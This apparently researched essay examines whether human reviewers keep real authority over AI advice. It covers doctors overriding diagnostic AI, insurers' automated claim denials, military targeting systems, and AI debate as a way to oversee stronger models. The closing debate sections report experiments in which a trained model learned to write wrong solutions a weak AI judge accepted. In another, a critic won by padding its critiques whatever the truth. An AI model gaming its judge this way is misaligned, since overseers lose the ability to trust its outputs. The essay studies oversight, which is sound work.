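|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Whenever she disagrees | 6 | 53 | 36 |
| In a random tenth of disagreements | 0.6 | 5 | 78 |
| In half the cases she can rescue and 5% of those she would spoil | 3 | 2.7 | 83 |
| In half the cases she can rescue and 2% of those she would spoil | 3 | 1.1 | 85 |
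| Only in the cases she can rescue | 6 | 0 | 89 |

To improve on the AI, the doctor has to be almost nine times as likely to override it when she is right and it is wrong as when the reverse is true. Her own opinion isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because in both she disagrees with the AI and thinks she is right. She needs a separate sign that the AI is wrong, such as a symptom its questions didn't cover or a test result that belongs to another patient.

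The required ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the doctor's. The AI's odds are 83 to 17, or 4.9, and the doctor's are 36 to 64, or 0.56, so the ratio is about 8.7. For the emergency cases, it is 4.5. The ratio is much lower when the two are closely matched. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency cases and physicians did so in 55 per cent. A physician reviewing that model would need to be only about 1.7 times as likely to override it when overriding is correct as when it is a mistake.

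When an AI makes fewer mistakes, a doctor has less reason to look for them and less practice in recognising them. Her overrides also have to be more selective to do any good. If she reviews all the advice carefully, she will spend most of her effort on advice that was right, but if she doesn't, she is rubber-stamping it.

Some critics conclude that the doctor should step aside. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out their argument that a human reviewer only adds noise if an AI consistently outperforms people at a task. The table supports this for a doctor who overrides the AI at random, but not for one who knows something the AI doesn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, it was the patient's history that helped the radiologists. A diagnosis is also only part of most medical decisions. A doctor may accept the AI's diagnosis of a slow-growing cancer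 and still be the one who finds out whether the patient would rather avoid surgery.

She would need to get that information herself. A system like MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to run, so a doctor who reads its file at the end will see only the evidence it requested. She is in much the same position as the judge in a case where the prosecutor designs the investigation, though the AI need not be biased toward a particular conclusion.

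### Do doctors and AI do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, many outside medicine. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. This fits the arithmetic above, because people need to be much more selective when they review an adviser that is better than they are.

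A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Amoei and colleagues, also found that doctors working with large language models didn't reliably outperform whichever of the two was better alone. Both reviews report averages, so they don't rule out particular hospitals or tasks where doctors improve on the AI.

Amoei and colleagues argue that the most important factor is whether the doctor and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the AI in 60, and both in 15, so the doctor's error rate is 9.5 per cent and the AI's is 7.5 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half as many as in the example.

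Still, this doctor could improve considerably on the AI alone. The AI alone is right in 80 cases and the doctor alone in 60, so she raises accuracy if she is more than a third more likely to override the AI when she is right than when it is right. With perfect judgement about whom to believe, the pair would be right 98.5 per cent of the time. Both are wrong in the other 15 cases, and discussion between them would not fix those unless someone looked for new evidence.

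There is some reason to hope that the real mistakes of doctors and AI differ enough. Amoei and colleagues cite work by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' mistakes differed from AI models' mistakes more than the models' mistakes differed from one another. But they also cite research on mammograms which found that tumours that radiologists have trouble diagnosing are hard for AI too.

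They want each hospital to measure how often the AI and its doctors make mistakes on the same patients before it starts using a system. The hospital would record the doctor's diagnosis and the AI's separately and compare both with the correct answer. They suggest rejecting a system if it and the doctors fail together more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. They calculate that a doctor and an AI whose mistakes really were independent would pass with enough certainty in only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could check 20,000 diagnoses, and those that did would have to start again after a major update.

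An audit also describes doctors as they were before they started working with the AI. If they learn to defer to it, they will start to repeat its mistakes, and the overlap will grow even if the AI doesn't change. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to keep measuring the overlap after the system is in use.

### Losing the ability to check

Doctors may also get worse at the task itself. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for polyps in the bowel, and an AI can mark suspicious areas on her screen as she works. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found colonoscopies reveal more polyps with AI than without it.

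In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how endoscopists who had become used to this help performed without it. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in about 28 per cent of patients before the introduction and about 22 per cent afterwards.

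Critics raised the serious objection that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to use the AI, so other changes in the same months, such as in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, could have caused the drop. Even if the AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They may have got into the habit of waiting for the marker, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. A trial could settle both questions by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it for several more.

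The loss of skill might not matter for patients as long as the AI keeps working, since the doctor and the AI together may still find more than the doctor used to find alone. But it matters a great deal for the doctor's real authority. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor's own accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent. To improve on the AI when they disagreed, she used to have to be 2.25 times as likely to override it if it was wrong as if it was right. Now she has to be 3.9 times as likely. She is probably also worse at telling when the AI is wrong, because spotting a bad diagnosis takes largely the same knowledge as making a good one.

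In Aghion and Tirole's terms, checking the AI's opinion now takes the doctor more effort, so she will do less of it. With less practice, she will find checking harder still, though her formal right to refuse the AI's advice does not change.

Cognitive forcing may be more useful for preserving doctors' skills than for catching errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion could help them keep their skills, although it takes longer. This would matter most for doctors in training, who have no earlier skills to rely on. A hospital could also have its doctors handle some cases entirely without AI, but those patients might get a worse diagnosis for the sake of future patients.

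### Knowledge that nobody replaces

A doctor can learn things from a difficult case that also help other doctors, but she has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how hard to think about the case. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The model isn't specifically about medicine, but a medical example shows how it works.

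In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease usually develops, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how this patient has responded to treatment. Each makes the other more valuable. When a doctor works out for herself why a treatment failed, she learns about her patient and also a little about the disease. What she learns about the disease eventually adds to the general knowledge that all doctors share.

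Suppose an AI gives accurate advice about each patient. Every doctor sensibly puts in less effort, and in the short run her decisions get better. But general knowledge grows more slowly, and existing knowledge becomes less useful as conditions change. With less general knowledge, a doctor learns less from studying a case herself, so she puts in even less effort. If doctors cut their effort sharply when it brings less benefit, and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse". More accurate advice makes people better off in the long run only up to a point, beyond which it makes them worse off.

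One remedy in the model is to make the AI's advice deliberately less precise. MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the policy as a temporary moratorium on such AI while general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Athey and colleagues also found a case for less reliable AI, but their aim was to keep one company's employees working rather than to protect knowledge that benefits everyone. For either purpose, the limit would be very hard to justify to a patient whose diagnosis was wrong because a regulator had imposed it. Better ways of sharing what people learn are a much more attractive remedy, and in the model they always help.

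*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that the model shows how a collapse could happen, but not that one is likely. It points out that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and that earlier technologies caused similar alarm. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection in an extension of their model, where AI generates some knowledge of its own. General knowledge then falls to a low level but doesn't vanish.

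*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* offers some evidence of the first step, citing a 25 per cent decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean that programmers know less, and doctors have journals, case conferences and teaching hospitals, which don't depend on volunteers.

Medicine also relies on older doctors to teach younger ones, which the model leaves out. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations don't overlap, and argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the main results. Senior doctors who learned to diagnose without AI could slow the loss, but only while they are still working, and only if their students practise on cases where the AI hasn't already given the answer.

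## Insurance denials and military targets approved in seconds

Health insurers also employ doctors to decide whether to pay for care that another doctor has ordered. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor can approve the claim whatever the company's software recommends, but she needs time to use that authority, and her employer decides how much she gets.

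### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". A 2023 investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that the medical director who signed the denial letter had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

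Cigna calls the system behind these denials PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each claim with the list and sends any that don't match to a medical director for denial. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

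At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, on which a doctor who opened every file would soon have fallen far behind her colleagues.

Careful review would have defeated the purpose of the system. In 2014, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Even at $200 each, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save.

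Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

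Muney may be right about many of those claims, but the process gave Cigna almost no chance to notice when he was wrong. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

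PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. The people who wrote its list decided which claims Cigna would refuse, and the doctors signed the refusals.

### A target of 1 per cent

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses a more sophisticated program called nH Predict for older patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints an investigation of it by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT. A case manager enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation. The program finds similar people in a database of six million patients and predicts how many days the patient will need to stay. The case manager can approve more days, but only a physician can deny payment for them.

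According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, in 2022 UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping their patients' total days within 3 per cent of the program's prediction. In 2023, it reduced the margin to less than 1 per cent. If the program predicted 100 days for a group of ten patients, they could stay a combined 101 days at most. A case manager who let one patient stay three extra days for intravenous antibiotics would need the others to leave a total of two days early.

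Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. Another case manager usually had 27 patients and, in one recent week, 40. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week leaves one hour for each patient's records, meetings and phone calls, including any work to justify a longer stay.

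A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but patients' actual needs vary around them with a standard deviation of five days. She has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of ten days, and lets each stay exactly as long as necessary. Her total will exceed the 3 per cent margin about 27 per cent of the time, and the 1 per cent margin about 42 per cent of the time. Whether one employee meets the target mostly reflects luck and how closely she follows the predictions. Among 100,000 patients, the variation would nearly cancel out, so a company-wide total more than 1 per cent above the prediction would suggest that the predicted stays were too short.

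A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 122 physicians make every decision to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

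The memorandum does say that case managers use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. This gives the program some influence even if every physician ignores it. If it predicts 14 days for one patient and 20 for another with the same needs, the first may face a review nearly a week earlier. Because physicians make mistakes, each extra review is another chance of a wrong denial. Gloria Bent told the reporters that she won appeals against two denials of her husband's care after brain surgery. A third denial came a few days later, and she lost that appeal.

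Critics often say that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to a lawsuit alleging that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the reversals are weak evidence of how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. But when so few patients appeal, the company also can't use the lack of complaints as evidence that its denials were right.

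### The lawsuits and the rules

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose rehabilitation UnitedHealth stopped covering after about 19 days, sued the company in November 2023 along with other patients. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that UnitedHealth doesn't allow employees to depart from nH Predict's recommendations. It also cites a Senate report's finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019, when it began using naviHealth, to 22.7 per cent in 2022. Stricter managers could have caused this increase as easily as nH Predict, and the pandemic changed which patients needed care.

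A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims mainly concern whether UnitedHealth broke its own promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors from November 2017 onwards. It postpones deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and requires it to be ready for trial by December 2027.

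The suit against Cigna over PxDx is also ongoing. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge allowed part of it to proceed in March 2025. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he found that three patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision, so they have difficulty choosing the right system to sue over. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which also mentions a similar suit in Connecticut. The California trial is set for 30 November 2027.

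Since 2024, Medicare has required private insurers to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that doesn't account for them. Insurers may still use software to help predict how long a patient will stay. A California law that took effect in January 2025 goes further by allowing only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

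These rules guarantee a clinician formal authority. Many states already had such a rule when Cigna's doctors were signing 50 denials in ten seconds, and a former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the system. A new rule will have more effect if regulators also check how long the reviews take and how often the reviewer disagrees.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, published allegations about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify people as suspected militants. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people, according to a summary of the allegations by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the army approved the use of these lists early in the war without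 requiring officers to examine the machine's reasons or the underlying intelligence. One officer said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

The army disputes this. The Conversation quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, considers the two accounts partly compatible because both have a person approving each target. They differ on how much analysis follows the machine's initial assessment. An army can also require an independent examination that its officers don't carry out. Records of how long analysts kept each file open and how many targets they rejected would help settle this, much as Cigna's internal records did for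 PxDx.

If the officer's account is accurate, he would have stopped a strike on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, so he had real authority over that one kind of error but none over whether a man was a fighter. If Lavender was wrong about one in ten of the 37,000 people it marked, 3,700 of them were not militants, and checking their sex would have saved none of the men.

Lack of staff only partly explains such short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the time a loan officer at the Zhejiang lender spends meeting an applicant, the work would take 18,500 hours, which 50 officers working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. The army may not have had 50 suitable officers to spare, and it may have wanted to strike sooner, but its commanders would still have been choosing speed over longer checks.

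### A thousand targets in a day

The American military's Maven system, which uses Palantir software, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

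A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available for each depends on how many people review them. The table assumes that the reviewers did all their reviewing within those 24 hours, did nothing else and took no breaks.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Reviewers who must examine each target | Time each reviewer has per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 14 minutes |
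| 50 | 1 | 72 minutes |
| 50 | 5 | 14 minutes |

The military would need 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 63 people in eight-hour shifts, to give every target the half hour that a Zhejiang applicant gets. That is not many for the American armed forces. Planners may also have approved many of the targets weeks earlier, when they could have had far more time than the table suggests. The number of strikes therefore can't show that anyone approved the Minab strike in seconds.

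More time might not have prevented it either. If the file contained an old image of the site, a reviewer could study it for an hour and still approve the strike, unless she could get a newer one. If someone warned that the building was a school and nobody acted on the warning, that person had information that should have changed the decision but lacked the power to stop the strike. Longer reviews would help most if the officers had good evidence but trusted the software instead.

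Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even if both companies are right, the officers may have relied too heavily on the system. The investigators would need to establish what information the person who approved the strike saw, how old it was, and which warnings that person received.

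### Who has to explain themselves

Time pressure and targets both make it costly to disagree with the software. Having to justify a disagreement has a similar effect, as Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found when they interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They sorted the systems into three roles:

- An *assistant* supports a decision that the worker makes, and judging or overriding its output is a normal part of the job. The radiologists and other doctors in the study worked this way.
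- An *arbiter* makes the decision, and the worker has to explain it to someone else. Bank employees told customers that the system had refused their loans, often without knowing why.
- A *manager* gives instructions or recommendations that workers are expected to follow, and anyone who departs from them has to justify it.

A system that only makes recommendations can still be a manager in this sense. A recruiting director said his team usually accepted the AI's recommendation and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He had the same formal right to disagree as a radiologist, but overriding the software is a normal part of a radiologist's job.

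According to the former employees, nH Predict was officially there to assist case managers, but in practice it directed their work. Case managers also had to defend the tool to patients' families. Lynch said some relatives screamed at her, and she told them she was just a messenger. Lee and colleagues found that the bank employees were likewise answerable for decisions they had no power to change.

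How much authority people keep also depends on enforcement. A restaurant worker in the study said that a manager sometimes checked whether the crew was following the scheduling software. The crew would follow it for a while and then go back to doing what they preferred. They kept some real authority because their employer checked only occasionally. NaviHealth could compare every patient's stay with a prediction, so its case managers had far less room to ignore the program. The study included only 16 people, so it can't establish how common these arrangements are.

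### How an employer takes control through software

In these insurance cases, the employer, rather than the software, gains the authority that the therapist loses. An experienced therapist who has met a patient knows better than an executive whether the patient can manage the stairs at home, and that knowledge used to give the therapist real authority. Before nH Predict, an executive who wanted shorter stays would have had trouble telling a justified extension from a generous one. With the program, the executive has a predicted discharge date for every patient and can ask the therapist to explain each departure from it, even if the executive knows nothing about the patient and the prediction is inaccurate.

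Staff described the same program working differently under different owners, which is the best evidence that the employer made the difference. Former employees told Ross and Herman that nH Predict was useful for understanding patients' needs, and that the trouble was how managers applied it. They said they had more freedom to use their clinical judgement before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. These are the recollections of a few people, most of them anonymous and one of them dismissed, and UnitedHealth denies that it gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. But the internal documents support their account of the tightening target.

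Case managers' freedom to depart from the prediction depends on what their employer measures. If naviHealth had judged them by how many patients recovered at home without returning to hospital, they could have departed from the prediction whenever they thought it was wrong. Measuring how closely they follow the prediction discourages this, because even a departure that helps the patient counts against them.

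An employer can also gain from leaving formal authority with its staff. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, Cigna needs a doctor's signature on a denial, even if someone else made the real decision by writing the list. The doctor's name is on the letter, and she may take the blame if the denial was wrong.

We can test who controls such decisions by asking whose change of mind would alter them. A Cigna doctor who decided to read every file would have cleared fewer cases, and the company could have sent the rest to her colleagues. But if the executives had taken vitamin D tests off the list, Cigna would have paid for van Terheyden's without changing its software or its doctors.

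## Two AI advisers who argue before a less informed judge

Giving an insurance reviewer an afternoon instead of 1.2 seconds to review a claim helps little if she can't follow the reasoning she is given. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses, and many let each side call its own. Some AI researchers similarly want two AI advisers to argue before a judge, who makes the decision. The judge would know less than either adviser, but each adviser would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

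### Advisers who want different things

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two well-informed experts in turn. In the earlier example, only the expert knows the right size for a budget. If he wants 10 more than his superior does, she gains nothing by also consulting someone who wants 20 more than she does, but she always gains by consulting someone who wants less than she does. She still won't learn everything from one round of advice, though she can if the experts are allowed to rebut each other.

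Opposed advisers may also look harder for evidence than a single adviser would. Suppose a town might expand its hospital, shrink it or leave it alone, and pays a consultant only if it acts on his findings. Once he has found a good reason to expand, he doesn't want to find an equally good reason to shrink, because the town would then do nothing. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) showed that it can be better to hire one consultant for each side. The one who favours expansion then gains from any evidence for it, whatever his opponent finds. He will hide evidence against it, so the town relies on his opponent to find that. The same reasoning applies to an AI if its developer trains it with rewards for persuading people.

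Adding a second adviser doesn't always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen found in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that experts may investigate less when others are also investigating, so a decider can do better with one biased expert than with two who have opposite biases. Karakoç (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* about a decider who worries that her experts may secretly be extremists.

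### How a rival makes checking cheaper

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

An example adapted from theirs shows why this might be true. An AI reports the total of a company's 1,024 invoices, but it has overstated one of them. The judge has no time to add up 1,024 figures, and if she opens one invoice at random, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the overstated one. A rival AI that knows the right figures can help her. The first AI has to give a separate total for each half of the list. If the two add up to its overall figure, at least one of them is false, and the rival says which. The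 first AI then has to split that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten rounds the AIs disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can open to settle the dispute, having done only ten additions.

If the first AI was honest and the rival was lying, the invoice would match the first AI's figure, so the judge doesn't need to know in advance whom to trust. But she has to see the original invoice, because if an adviser could forge it, she would have only one AI's word against the other's.

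The same approach can work for questions outside arithmetic. Suppose a traveller is choosing between Alaska and Bali. One adviser warns that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes two weeks. The choice now depends on how long the express service takes, which she can look up without having to hear every fact about both places.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI. But Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method, and a system trained this way could answer without debating. A manager who used it would again have only one adviser. The people who judged the training debates would have shaped the advice, but she would need a rival adviser to argue against it if she wanted to test it herself.

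### Human judges with one adviser and with two

Three experiments have compared a debate between two AI advisers to a single adviser whom the judge can question. In each experiment, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Software marked which of the advisers' quotations were genuine. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, with advisers who could cite relevant research. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that most people know little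 about. In that study, the advisers had no documents hidden from the judges.

| Experiment | What only the advisers had | Right answers before and after a debate | Before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60%, 88% | 60%, 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Research to cite | 63%, 70% | 61%, 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | No documents | 41%, 58% | 51%, 49% |

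The 60 per cent in the first row comes from people who answered without any adviser.

Rahman and colleagues' figures also show how much control a single adviser had. Judges began about equally accurate whichever side the adviser took, but they ended up right 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. The adviser's choice of side therefore moved their accuracy by 47 points. Half of the judges who started with the right answer and met an adviser arguing against it gave it up.

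These figures also suggest that the comparison is unfair to the single adviser. If it had been right more than about 70 per cent of the time, instead of half, its judges would have done better than those who saw a debate. Today's leading models would probably exceed 70 per cent easily on claims like these. A judge who only wants to get as many answers right as possible may therefore do best with one good adviser. A debate is more useful if she can't tell how good the adviser is, or if the adviser's maker wants her to reach a particular answer.

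The improvement that Carro and colleagues found is large but uncertain. Their debate judges started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of the 16-point rise may only reflect bad luck at the start. With only about 90 judges, their final accuracy of 58 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing either. But another group's results make a real benefit more likely. Its members improved from 52 to 63 per cent after each read a debate, and did not improve further when they then discussed it together.

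### What the judge can check

A judge who hears a debate doesn't always do better than a judge with no adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges on nine kinds of task. When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, it helped little or not at all.

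Hidden information can't be the whole explanation, because people in Carro and colleagues' experiment improved without any hidden documents, though they lacked facts the AI had learned in training. The AI judges in the same study probably knew many of those facts already, and their results were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, and a small open model, Gemma, fell from 72 to 48. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief she already holds.

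Information also helps a judge more if she can verify it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges who did best knew which quotations were genuine. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* cites earlier work with human advisers in which many judges went wrong because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A rival adviser can quote the passage that the first one left out.

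*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles where nothing was hidden from them. One AI proposed a solution and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

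In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after seeing the critic's view. It treated that view as testimony to summarise. A second adviser can therefore give a judge two opinions to defer to and make the judge even less inclined to check independently. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, rebuttals can bring out the truth, but here they made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit.

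### Arguments too long to check

Irving and colleagues worried about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One adviser says the first mistake is on page 1,729, and the other says the step there follows from an earlier theorem. They can narrow the dispute to one small step, but the judge may not understand its terms. A dishonest adviser might also build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in time.

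*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a mathematical reply to the second worry. It describes debates that the honest side can expect to win with limited computing, even against an opponent with far more. This works only if the task breaks down into steps the judge can check. Calculations often break down this way, but the case for a merger may rest on 40 weak signs, with no single fact the judge could check to settle the debate.

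*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds the human error rate into its guarantees, because people also make mistakes when they check. If the judge gets each of the 11 checks in the invoice example right 99 per cent of the time, she will get all 11 right in about 90 per cent of debates. That rate is good enough for a routine audit, but perhaps not for approving a military strike.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes

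Two advisers can't correct an error they share. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge will hear no objection. They are then like Krishna and Morgan's two experts who both want a bigger budget.

In real use, two copies of a model might both start from the same false belief. The experiments with human judges mostly can't detect this problem, because the researchers assigned one AI to each answer, so one AI always argued for the correct answer.

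Copies of the same model can still catch some of each other's mistakes, because finding a flaw is a different task from producing an answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker AI judge. Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training against an answer key gave 77.3 per cent.

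Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap further. The nearest evidence is about AI judges rather than debaters. Carro and colleagues put AI judges in panels of three after a debate. When all three were copies of one model, a judge who alone was right gave up its answer 26 per cent of the time, and a judge who alone was wrong did so 18 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, the lone right judge gave up its answer 19 per cent of the time and the lone wrong judge 26 per cent. This reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven, and the researchers also gave the mixed judges different personas, which may explain part of it.

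### When the better talker wins

A dishonest debater may win by arguing well. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, which supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

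That advantage can disappear when training rewards winning. In early runs of the 2026 mathematics experiment, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques, which the AI judge favored, and soon won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues concede that it also kept the critic from explaining difficult points. They think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them.

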